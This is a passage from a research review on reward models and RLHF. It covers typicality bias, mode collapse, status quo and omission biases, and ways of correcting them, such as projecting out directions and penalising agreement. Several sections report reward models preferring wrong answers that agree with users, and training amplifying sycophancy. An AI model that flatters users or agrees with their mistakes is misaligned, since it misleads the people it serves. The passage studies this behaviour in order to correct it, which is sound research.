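Suppose *β* is 0.1 and answers have 100 tokens. Putting 0.57 straight into the original formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn the 60–40 split into 94–6. The corrected exponent is 1.057, which gives about 61–39. This is a very mild narrowing, roughly equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.95.

The correction matters less for very short answers. With two tokens, the same numbers give an exponent of 3.85 and a split of 83–17. This might help explain why chatbots keep naming the same few American states when asked to name one. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate *α* separately for answers that short.

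The direction of the effect therefore follows from the mathematics whenever *α* is positive, but the ratings don't show that the effect is large. Zhang and colleagues say that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. To support this claim with their formula, they would need an *α* on the right scale and the *β* that developers use.

The model also can't hold for every text, since a term that always rises with probability implies that people like the most probable text best. Research on generated text has found that quality falls at both extremes of probability, partly because the most probable text can be very repetitive.

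### Is the lean a mistake?

Even a precise estimate of *α* wouldn't show that the lean is a bias. The HelpSteer test treats correctness as the only source of an answer's true value, so *α* also includes the effect of any other quality that makes an answer both more helpful and more predictable.

Suppose one correct answer about resetting a router lists the steps in order, and another gives them out of order in one long sentence. People will rate the first as more helpful, and a base model will probably assign it a higher probability, because most instructions list steps in order. This pair raises the estimate of *α* even though nobody has made a mistake. If answers that are one unit likelier per token are on average 0.57 units clearer, and annotators value clarity for its own sake, the regression will estimate *α* as 0.57 even when annotators have no typicality bias.

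Matching answers on correctness ratings may not fully control for correctness either, because two answers with the same rating can still differ in accuracy. *When are likely answers right?* finds that more probable answers are often more correct, depending on the task, the model and the way it generates text. The regression also doesn't hold length fixed, which may matter because people may prefer longer answers, and later tokens are usually easier to predict than the first few.

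The psychological research gives some reason to think that part of *α* is error. Someone who rates a claim as truer because it reads smoothly has made a mistake by their own standards. But, as with *k*, this doesn't show how much of the measured *α* is error.

Familiarity can also do harm when no annotator has made a mistake. Each annotator may genuinely prefer the coffee pun to the alternative in a single comparison, but few people would want to hear it five times in a row. Variety is a property of a set of answers, so a reward model that scores answers one at a time can't represent it. The error is in the form of the reward function, and subtracting *α* would be a crude fix.

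### An attempt to separate familiarity from quality

The obvious way to isolate typicality bias is to collect pairs of texts that differ only in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried this with very short stories by one language model, Zephyr. They measured each story's surprise as its average negative log-likelihood per token under a model from another family. They looked for stories with higher surprise that were still good, and rated samples themselves without knowing which story was which.

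| How they sought a less predictable story | Change in surprise per token | Coherence of four less predictable versions (1–5) | Coherence of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for an unlikely story | −0.03 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Raising the sampling temperature to 1.3 | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Picking the less predictable of two ordinary stories | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

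Asking had no clear effect, and both of the other methods produced some broken stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. One story in the high-temperature row turned out to be more predictable than its partner. The raters judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs. But one of the less predictable stories scored 4.5, and they judged it both better and more creative than its partner.

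Eight pairs and two raters, who were also the researchers, can't establish how predictability and quality relate in general. But the failure supports the argument about HelpSteer. If less predictable text is more often broken, annotators who mark it down are judging its quality correctly. A test of typicality bias has to show separately that its less predictable texts are good, perhaps by using human stories that readers have already rated.

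### Do trained models acquire the taste?

Nik Khah and Bahreini also looked for typicality bias in model judges, language models that compare other models' answers. Their main study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. DPO trains it on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. At each stage, the model wrote stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

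The models' stories became more predictable with training. Measured by a base model from the other family, average surprise per token was 7% to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models than for their base model, and 24% to 25% lower for the trained Zephyr models than for theirs. Nearly all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on ranked pairs, and DPO didn't extend it. This is evidence against annotators' preferences as the main cause in these two families, but it doesn't rule them out, because the example answers used in fine-tuning may have come from a model already trained on human preferences.

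Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The samples were small, so the true change could be larger, but Nik Khah and Bahreini put it at no more than about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Their OLMo-2 judges slightly preferred predictable stories at every stage, including the base model, while the Zephyr judges showed no such preference.

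As a rough comparison, an *α* of 0.57 to 0.65 means that one extra unit of log-likelihood per token raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to between 64% and 66%. On the same scale, the upper bounds for the trained judges correspond to an increase of at most 7 percentage points. If training had given these judges a new lean as strong as the HelpSteer annotators', the study would probably have detected it. However, its bounds come from only ten writing prompts, and stories are a different kind of text from the answers in HelpSteer.

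A more basic limit of the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues' theory is about the score a reward model learns from annotators, and none of these judges was a reward model. They are language models that answer a question with "A" or "B", and the wording of the question strongly affected their choices. When asked for the "more creative" story, one trained judge chose a scrambled version of the text over the original 87% of the time. A language model could reward familiar text during its training and still show little preference for it when asked for an opinion.

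Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study in which fully trained model judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did. This contrasts with their own finding, but the two are compatible, because a judge could have preferred predictable text before it was trained on human feedback.

### Reward models and the styles of particular chatbots

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best on a standard benchmark. They asked whether the scores depended on which language model an answer sounded like.

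For each of ten chat models, they measured how probable an answer was under that model, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A positive result means the answer fits that model's style better than the others'. They then correlated this difference with the reward for 4,800 answers to real users' requests.

The correlations were weak but statistically significant. They averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for the five reward models, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the rewards ranked the answers. Each reward model also had stronger correlations, of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value, with particular chat models. Some of these were positive and some negative, so the reward model gave higher scores to some styles and lower scores to others.

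This doesn't test typicality bias, although it looks like a lean towards the familiar. Typicality bias should favour answers that all ten chat models give a high probability, but the subtraction brings the measure for such an answer close to zero for every model. A better test would correlate the reward with the probability that base models give the answer, while holding quality fixed.

The correlations also don't show how much of the style effect is an error. Few users care whether an answer sounds like one company's chatbot or another's, but one chatbot may write more clearly or lay out its answers better. The measure doesn't separate those advantages from style.

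### Other reasons for narrow answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers too similar or too varied, so overly similar answers aren't in themselves a sign of typicality bias.

They measure diversity by the chance that two answers to the same request match, and divide the model's chance by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive. In the example with two answers, moving from 60–40 to 69–31 raises the chance of a match from 52% to 57%, a ratio of 1.1.

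Three of the four chat models tested started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on questions from large social surveys. The fourth started closest to the human level, became more repetitive after a little fine-tuning and then recovered. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming tasks, two models started with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

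Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in diversity must vanish as a model gets closer to the distribution it is learning to imitate, so some mode collapse comes from too little data. More data would not remove typicality bias, because more verdicts from annotators with the same lean would only make the estimate of *α* more precise. If adding data from the same source makes a model's answers more varied, at least part of the collapse was due to a shortage of data.

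### Advice that favours the present state

A reward model can favour familiar wording without favouring the status quo. One chatbot answer might use stock phrases to tell the lecturer to change her pension, and another might use unusual wording to tell her to leave it alone. Typicality bias would favour the first answer, while a lean towards the status quo would favour the second.

A lean towards familiar text would coincide with status quo bias if base models assigned higher probability to advice to stay than to advice to change, but that depends on what people have written. On a forum where most commenters urge change, the familiar advice is to change.

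The nearest evidence concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action. *CogBias* (2026), which tests language models for cognitive biases, distinguishes it from status quo bias, as psychologists did in the early 1990s. The two biases favour different choices when keeping the present state requires action. If the lecturer's scheme will move her to a new fund unless she signs a form, status quo bias favours signing, while omission bias favours doing nothing.

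*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. A second study, with 474 participants, found the same pattern. A third, with 491, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed a strong omission bias there, but people didn't.

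The second study also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Tests for a status quo effect have to allow for this. Suppose a model recommends moving to fund B 27% of the time when the question is "Should I move to B?", and 50% of the time when it is "Should I stay in A?". In log-odds these are −1 and 0, which average to −0.5, or 38%. The lean towards "no" accounts for the difference between the two rates. A researcher who used only the first question would overestimate the model's lean towards A.

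Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. Reward models are therefore a plausible source, but the biases could also come from training on example answers, which is usually part of fine-tuning too.

Other tests suggest that the lean varies between models. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes 42% of the time and no 31%, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, said yes 99% of the time. When saving the group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said yes and o1-mini did so 40% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are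 weak evidence about current models.

Small changes in presentation can also change models' answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the answers just by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that some earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold.

Researchers have found something closer to a status quo effect in how models treat their own answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its first answer when the prompt displayed that answer as its own. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, the model changed its mind 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. The effect concerns the model's own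 past choice, so it doesn't show whether the model would advise a user to keep hers.

### What nobody has measured in reward models

None of these studies tests reward models for omission bias or a status quo effect, and a search of preprints found no study that does. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, but ran them on language models that answer questions, not on reward models. *OMIT the Action* (2026) introduces a benchmark for omission bias and tries to reduce the bias only by changing the prompt. It does not establish how the bias emerges during instruction tuning or RLHF.

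The closest result for reward models is about agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could rank correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A reward model that favours agreement will tend to prefer advice to keep the lecturer's equal split if she writes that she thinks it is fine, and advice to change it if she writes that she is tired of it. A test for a status quo effect therefore needs a user who says which fund she has but not what she thinks of it.

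Such a test would take little effort. A researcher could write two answers, one recommending fund A and one recommending fund B, and have the reward model score both for a user who holds A and for a user who holds B. Suppose the answer recommending A scores 1.2 higher than the other when the user holds A, and 0.4 lower when the user holds B. As in the two-fund example, half the sum gives a general advantage for A of 0.4, and half the difference gives a status quo effect of 0.8. Most reward models give the same text the same score every time, so the researcher needs many different scenarios but doesn't need to repeat trials.

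"Keep your current fund" may be a more common phrase than "move to fund B", in which case typicality bias would look like a status quo effect. To control for this, the researcher could write several versions of each answer and compare those to which a base model assigns equal probability. The researcher could also add scenarios where the user must sign a form to stay in the current fund, which would separate the status quo effect from omission bias.

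A positive result would still need interpreting, because good advice depends on what the user already has. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that anyone who removes cognitive biases from a model must first decide which ones it should keep. The clearest scenario would offer two funds that are identical except for their fees, with a free, instant switch between them. If a reward model scored advice to stay in the more expensive fund above advice to switch, hardly anyone would call that a preference worth learning.

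## Can the lean be corrected when training on human feedback?

A developer who found that a reward model favoured keeping an expensive fund over an identical cheaper one could try to correct that lean by changing how people give feedback, the data, the reward model's scores, or how users prompt the finished model. Researchers have proposed remedies of each kind, but for other problems, such as a lean towards long answers, flattery or a narrow range of stories. None of the experiments below tests the status quo effect, so applying their results to it is an inference.

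### Changing how people give feedback

Reward learning goes wrong when people don't compare options the way the learner assumes. The usual response is to look for a better assumption, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer.

Their subjects compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route across a grid. Suppose each move loses one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination, six moves away, adds 50. One route goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, so it has scored −2. Another goes three moves towards the destination and has scored −3. Someone who adds up the points so far prefers the route with the coin, while someone who considers regret prefers the other, because the detour will lower the final score by five points. Most reward learning assumes that people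 add up the points so far.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- They displayed each route's points or regret next to it, with about 40 people in each group.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two numbers and had them practise, with 10 people in each group.
- They changed only the question, with 9 people in each group. Instead of asking which path people preferred, they asked which had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

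Showing people the numbers and teaching people to calculate them each moved judgements towards the rule the researchers had chosen. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for the question about immediate outcomes. In a version of the task with random events, a question designed to steer people towards a third rule significantly moved them towards the regret rule instead.

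The learned rewards usually improved too, leading to near-optimal driving more often. But although people taught to add up points followed that rule closely, the learner got a worse reward function from their judgments than from those of an untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with the rule. Getting people to judge as the learner assumes therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward function.

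Whether these methods reveal a preference or train one depends on what people wanted beforehand. Here the researchers knew, because they had first taught everyone the reward function. The interventions could change only how people used it to make judgments, and the researchers could check the learned reward against the one they had taught. Nobody can make that check for a decision such as choosing a pension, where researchers don't know beforehand what people want. Since the same techniques moved people towards either rule, following a rule after training is no evidence that it expresses a person's values.

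To reduce the status quo effect, a developer could ask annotators, "Which fund would you choose if you had neither?" Annotators would then have to ignore which fund they hold, so a reward model trained on their answers would treat any attachment to the current fund as irrelevant. If annotators regard that attachment as a mistake, their answers reveal their preference, but if they don't, the question replaces their preference with the developer's.

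A more cautious option follows from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' proposal to collect separate sets of verdicts under different rules. The developer could ask about the funds with and without a current holding and keep the two sets of verdicts apart. The difference between them would measure the status quo effect, and the developer would not have to decide whether that effect is an error.

### Adding counterexamples to the data

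Another remedy keeps people's judgments unchanged and adds artificial ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 requests and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result without it, so that both versions contained the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment counted as correct.

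Four reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. On these pairs, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) but a clear positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36). The training data may be partly responsible. For example, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time, and a reward model can learn to apply such an imbalance as a general rule.

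To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original verdict. The new data therefore contained many cases in which, say, an answer full of jargon lost. After further training on these examples, disagreement with the majority changed as follows:

| Exaggerated feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
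|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and had favoured flattery less often than people did. Since the answer with the feature loses in every new example, the method lowers the feature's reward whether or not it was too high.

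The method treats the majority's verdict as the true preference, so it can correct a reward model that exaggerates people's tastes, but it can't detect a mistake that most people share. If the annotators' verdicts contain typicality bias, a reward model that copied the bias perfectly would show no disagreement with those verdicts.

To correct the status quo effect, the developer would rewrite the request and keep the answers unchanged. If annotators compared two pieces of advice for a user who holds fund A, the developer could add a copy in which the user holds fund B and keep the same verdict. In the invented test of a reward model, advice to choose A led by 1.2 or trailed by 0.4, depending on which fund the user held. Training on such copies would push both results towards a lead of 0.4 for A, the average of the two.

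That would be right if the two funds differed only in their fees and switching between them were free. It would be wrong if leaving fund A triggered an exit charge, because good advice would then depend on which fund the user had. The developer has to know which cases are which before making the copies.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models that were already trained. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, a vector *h*, and calculates the score from it. To find the part of the vector that reflects length, they took correct solutions to school maths problems in short and long versions, averaging 171 and 477 words. They averaged the vectors for each version, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p*. They then removed from each new answer's vector whatever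 lay along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a linear function of the vector, with weights *w*, the new score is

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The correction subtracts an amount that depends on how strongly the answer shows the feature and how much the reward model rewards that feature. If the model penalizes the feature, *w·p* is negative and the correction raises the score, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which way the model leans.

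This was useful because the five reward models leaned in different directions. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, even when the long answer was correct and the short one wrong. The developers of the newer models had trained them on data chosen to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07 after the correction. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is within their five-point margin. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark.

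The same method reduced an excessive penalty for expressing uncertainty. In both cases, Fein and colleagues wrote down what a good reward model should do. They required only that length not make a wrong answer beat a right one. For uncertainty, they ranked a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. Few people would dispute these normative assumptions, and they are easy to apply because the questions have known answers.

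The method failed to correct the reward models' bias toward responses that agree with the user. It could reduce agreement with users' mistakes only by also reducing agreement with users who were right, or through other trade-offs. Fein and colleagues also classed the models' sensitivity to the styles of particular chatbots as resistant to correction.

A developer could look for a status quo direction by comparing answers that recommend the current fund with answers that recommend another. That direction would probably behave more like one for agreement than one for length, because staying is often good advice. The vector's features for sound advice and for advice to stay may therefore overlap, in which case removing one would damage the other. Removing a familiarity direction would cause a similar problem if clear answers also tend to be predictable.

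### Penalising agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose adjusting the reward during training to correct for agreement with the user. They first took questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

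That difference predicted the effect of using a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Choosing from more candidates made agreement more common on questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and rarer on the other questions.

Their correction subtracts a penalty *λ* from every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the base model. If *β* is again the weight on the penalty for moving away from the base model, then

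$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{E_{\text{agree}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}{E_{\text{correct}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}\right)$$

where the two averages run over the base model's agreeing answers and its correcting answers.

Suppose the base model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0, and *β* is 0.5. Ordinary training would multiply the odds of agreement by *e*², or about 7.4, and raise the rate to 65%. The formula gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the difference in scores and keeps the rate at 20%.

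Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting this limit is closer to what uncorrected training would have produced. They haven't trained a model with the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced flattery by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

To use the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. The method also assumes that the base model's rate of agreement is acceptable. A similar penalty on advice to stay would prevent training from strengthening a lean towards the status quo, but it would leave any lean the base model had learned from human writing. The developer would also need a list of cases in which staying is the wrong advice, in place of the list of false beliefs.

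Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human verdicts with explicit rules or feedback from other models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives reason for caution, because it found that language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### Subtracting familiarity

If annotators' verdicts contain a familiarity term, the obvious remedy is to estimate its strength and subtract it:

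$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the earlier formula for the trained model changes the exponent on the base model's probabilities from 1 + *α*/*β* to

$$1 + \frac{\alpha - \hat\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the estimate is perfect, the exponent is 1, and two equally good answers that the base model produces 60% and 40% of the time keep those shares after training. Like the penalty on agreement, this treats the base model's behaviour as the standard.

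The subtraction is very sensitive to error, though. Suppose a developer applies the per-token estimate of 0.57 to whole answers 100 tokens long, where the right value would be 0.0057. If *β* is 0.1, the exponent becomes about −4.6, and the answer that had a 60% share falls to 13%. A negative exponent favours text with the lowest probability under the base model, so the mild lean towards familiar answers would become a strong lean towards gibberish.

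Even on the right scale, the estimate may partly reflect clarity and other qualities people value, so subtracting all of it could remove reward that clear answers deserve.

### Asking for several answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues) changes the request and leaves the reward alone. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with collapsed output gives the most typical response to any request. It therefore repeats the same pun when asked for one joke, but a typical set of five contains different jokes. Asking for probabilities as well should bring the set closer to the range of jokes that the base model learned.

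In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity and raised human ratings by 25.7%. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and larger gains for more capable models.

The factor of 1.6 to 2.1 combines the effects of asking for several answers and asking for their probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for many answers can help even without asking for probabilities. They gave 18 models open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. The best single model scored 23.8% when the prompt asked for all possible answers in one list, 19.7% when it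 asked for two at a time and 18.5% when it asked for one.

Single answers were better on average than answers in the longer lists, and later answers in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. But Liu and colleagues measured quality with a reward model. If that model is biased toward familiar text, it will underrate the unusual answers that a long list is meant to bring out, and some of the apparent decline may come from how quality was measured.

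Both ways of asking assume that the user wants variety. That is reasonable for jokes, where many answers are about equally good, but the lecturer wants the advice that suits her, and she can't tell which that is from five recommendations with probabilities. A list could still help her notice options she had never considered. That would address inattention and leave the choice to her, but it wouldn't correct any lean in the reward model.

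### Keeping the base model's variety

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) build variety into the model itself. They put short notes before each passage of the pretraining text, describing its content, such as its topic, setting and characters. The model therefore learns to write notes first and then text that matches them.

Fine-tuning uses notes and answers together, but it updates only how the model writes the answer, not how it chooses the notes. The finished model still selects its subjects much as it did after pretraining, but its writing about them reflects the fine-tuning.

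In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests was nearly the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. Most of the benefit disappeared when Springer and colleagues left the notes out of pretraining or had the model answer without writing notes first, so a developer can't simply add the method to an existing model.

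They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on more examples made stories less varied, which seems to contradict the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that more data brought models closer to human variety. The two results are consistent if a model takes on the variety of its training data, whether wide or narrow. Springer and colleagues found this pattern in a controlled test with simple stories, where ordinary models trained on stories about fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The effect was much weaker with notes.

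These experiments trained models to imitate example answers rather than on human comparisons, so they don't test whether the method reduces typicality bias. It might still help, because it separates what a model writes about from how well it writes. But someone has to decide which choices the notes record, and the method assumes that the pretraining text has the right mix of those choices. That is plausible for the setting of a story. But if the notes recorded whether advice was to stay or to move, the model would give each kind of advice about as often as its pretraining text did, regardless of what was best for the user.

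### Who decides what should not count

Developers correcting for length have a good way to decide what the reward should ignore. They can count the words, hold correctness fixed, and be fairly sure that nobody wants a wrong solution because it is short, yet some still overcorrected.

Familiarity is harder to correct for because familiar text is often useful. The lecturer may want her yearly pension letter in her scheme's usual terms so that she can compare it with last year's. If she asks for a joke, she probably doesn't want one she has heard before. A correction that lowers the reward for familiar text by the same amount in every context would therefore improve her jokes but make her letters worse.

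The status quo effect is easier to isolate than familiarity, since a developer can change which fund the user holds without rewriting the advice. It is also less clearly an error than a preference for length, because the user's current fund should sometimes affect the advice. A developer would be safest starting with cases like the funds that differ only in their fees.

A correction built on those cases might also affect others. Fein and colleagues built their length correction from school maths problems, and it changed scores on a broad set of other requests. That wider effect was welcome for length, but a correction built from fund fees might also lower the score of advice to stay in a family home. The developer would therefore have to test it on cases where people have good reasons to stay.

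## How much damage does a wrong assumption about the bias do?

An assistant can mistake a status quo bias for a preference or a preference for a bias, and the two mistakes can do different amounts of harm. In the two-fund example, swapping the default showed that fund A was worth 0.5 units less than fund B, apart from a status quo effect of 1.5 units in favour of whichever fund the person held. If that effect is an error and the assistant treats it as a preference, the person stays in A and loses 0.5 units. If it is a preference and the assistant treats it as an error, the person ends up in B and loses 1.0 unit.

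These figures assume that everything else about the planner is right, which is never quite true. Inferring a reward with a planner that differs from the person's real one is called misspecification, and researchers disagree about how quickly the damage increases as the difference grows.

### A small error in the right place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove a worst-case result for tasks with a continuous range of actions. The learner picks the reward under which the recorded actions are most probable, given a planner, which is its model of how the person chooses actions. However small a limit one sets on the planner's error, a person could differ from the planner by less than that limit and still lead the learner to a reward whose parameters have a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

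A learner can infer the wrong preference even when its assumption about the bias is nearly right. For example, it might assume that savers, who can put any percentage of their money in stocks, make choices that spread smoothly around the percentage they like best. A saver who likes 90% fits this assumption except for a narrow spike of extra probability at 50%. The spike may hold only a thousandth of the total probability, but if all the recorded choices happen to fall there, the learner will infer that the saver likes 50%.

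Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the spikes have to fall exactly on the recorded choices, and this saver would almost never choose 50%. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan describes the danger as a tiny error "just in the right place".

A status quo effect adds probability in that place, at the option the person already has. It adds much more than a thousandth, so twelve years at 50% would be an ordinary record. This means we can't dismiss large reward errors as freak results. It isn't an example of a small error causing great damage, though, because a planner that leaves out such a large effect is already badly wrong.

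A model can fit the data well even if its assumption about the bias is wrong. Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that machine learning is good at predicting observed quantities but gives much less assurance about unobserved ones, such as a reward. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans applied this argument to IRL and pointed out that errors can also come from having only a short record for each person. One year of pension data, for instance, can't show whether a saver reviews her investment split every five years.

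### When better planners give better rewards

Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which the damage stays in proportion to the error. One is that a single reward fits the person's behaviour best. Another is that the person's real behaviour and the assumed planner are both strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward's parameters, always curves downwards by at least some amount *c*. Among other things, this requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. The error then has a limit:

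$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; E\left[\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here *θ\** denotes the true reward's parameters and *θ̃* the inferred ones. The planner error on the right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the person does (*π\**) and what the planner would predict given the true reward (*π̃*), averaged over the situations the person encounters.

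Hong and colleagues tested in simulation whether reward error stays in proportion to planner error. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went astray. Some of these people overestimated their control over where they went, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the planner error.

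Ten real people also played the landing game. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then tested planners ranging from near-optimal play to that policy. The closer the planner was to the human policy, the smaller the reward error, and no small error in the planner produced a terrible reward.

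This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve planners, but the tests were easier than most real problems. Only one number in the reward had to be inferred, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the right answer.

### Does a status quo effect meet the conditions?

Whether a status quo effect is log-concave depends on how it works. If it adds a fixed 1.5 to the log-odds of the current fund, raising the value of A always makes A more popular. The condition then holds as long as the learner can rule out extreme preferences.

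Suppose the effect is an error, A is always the default, and the learner knows that *d*, the value of A minus the value of B, is between −1 and 1. If the learner assumes a plain noisy-rational planner, the planner error is 0.26 and it learns a *d* of 1 instead of the true −0.5. Here *c* is about 0.07, so the formula limits the squared error to about 7. The actual squared error is 2.25, so the bound holds, but it is useless because the known range of *d* already limits the squared error to 4.

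The log-concavity condition can fail if people keep the current option without comparing it with the alternatives. For example, if someone does this 17% of the time, in line with Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, and otherwise makes noisy-rational choices, log-concavity fails once their probability of choosing the current option on its merits drops below about 29%. As the option gets worse, a larger share of the decisions to keep it are automatic, so their choices provide less information about how bad it is.

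Whether the planner error always goes in the same direction matters more than how large it is. Random mistakes average out over many choices, but a status quo effect with a fixed default does not. The table adds planner errors to the earlier comparison of fixed and rotating defaults, where the true *d* is −0.5.

| Default | Planner error | Learned value of *d* | Error in *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.26 | +1.0 | 1.5 |
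| A and B equally often | 0.21 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Rotating the default between funds A and B barely reduces the planner error, but the learner now ranks the funds correctly because the bias pushes choices towards A half the time and B the other half.

A developer can't use Hong and colleagues' measure to tell which planner is closer to the truth, because calculating it requires the true reward. If the status quo effect is a preference, the true reward already includes it, and the plain noisy-rational planner has no error. Adding a status quo bias to the planner would then introduce one.

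### What the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors each standard planner tolerates under two criteria. The weaker criterion requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

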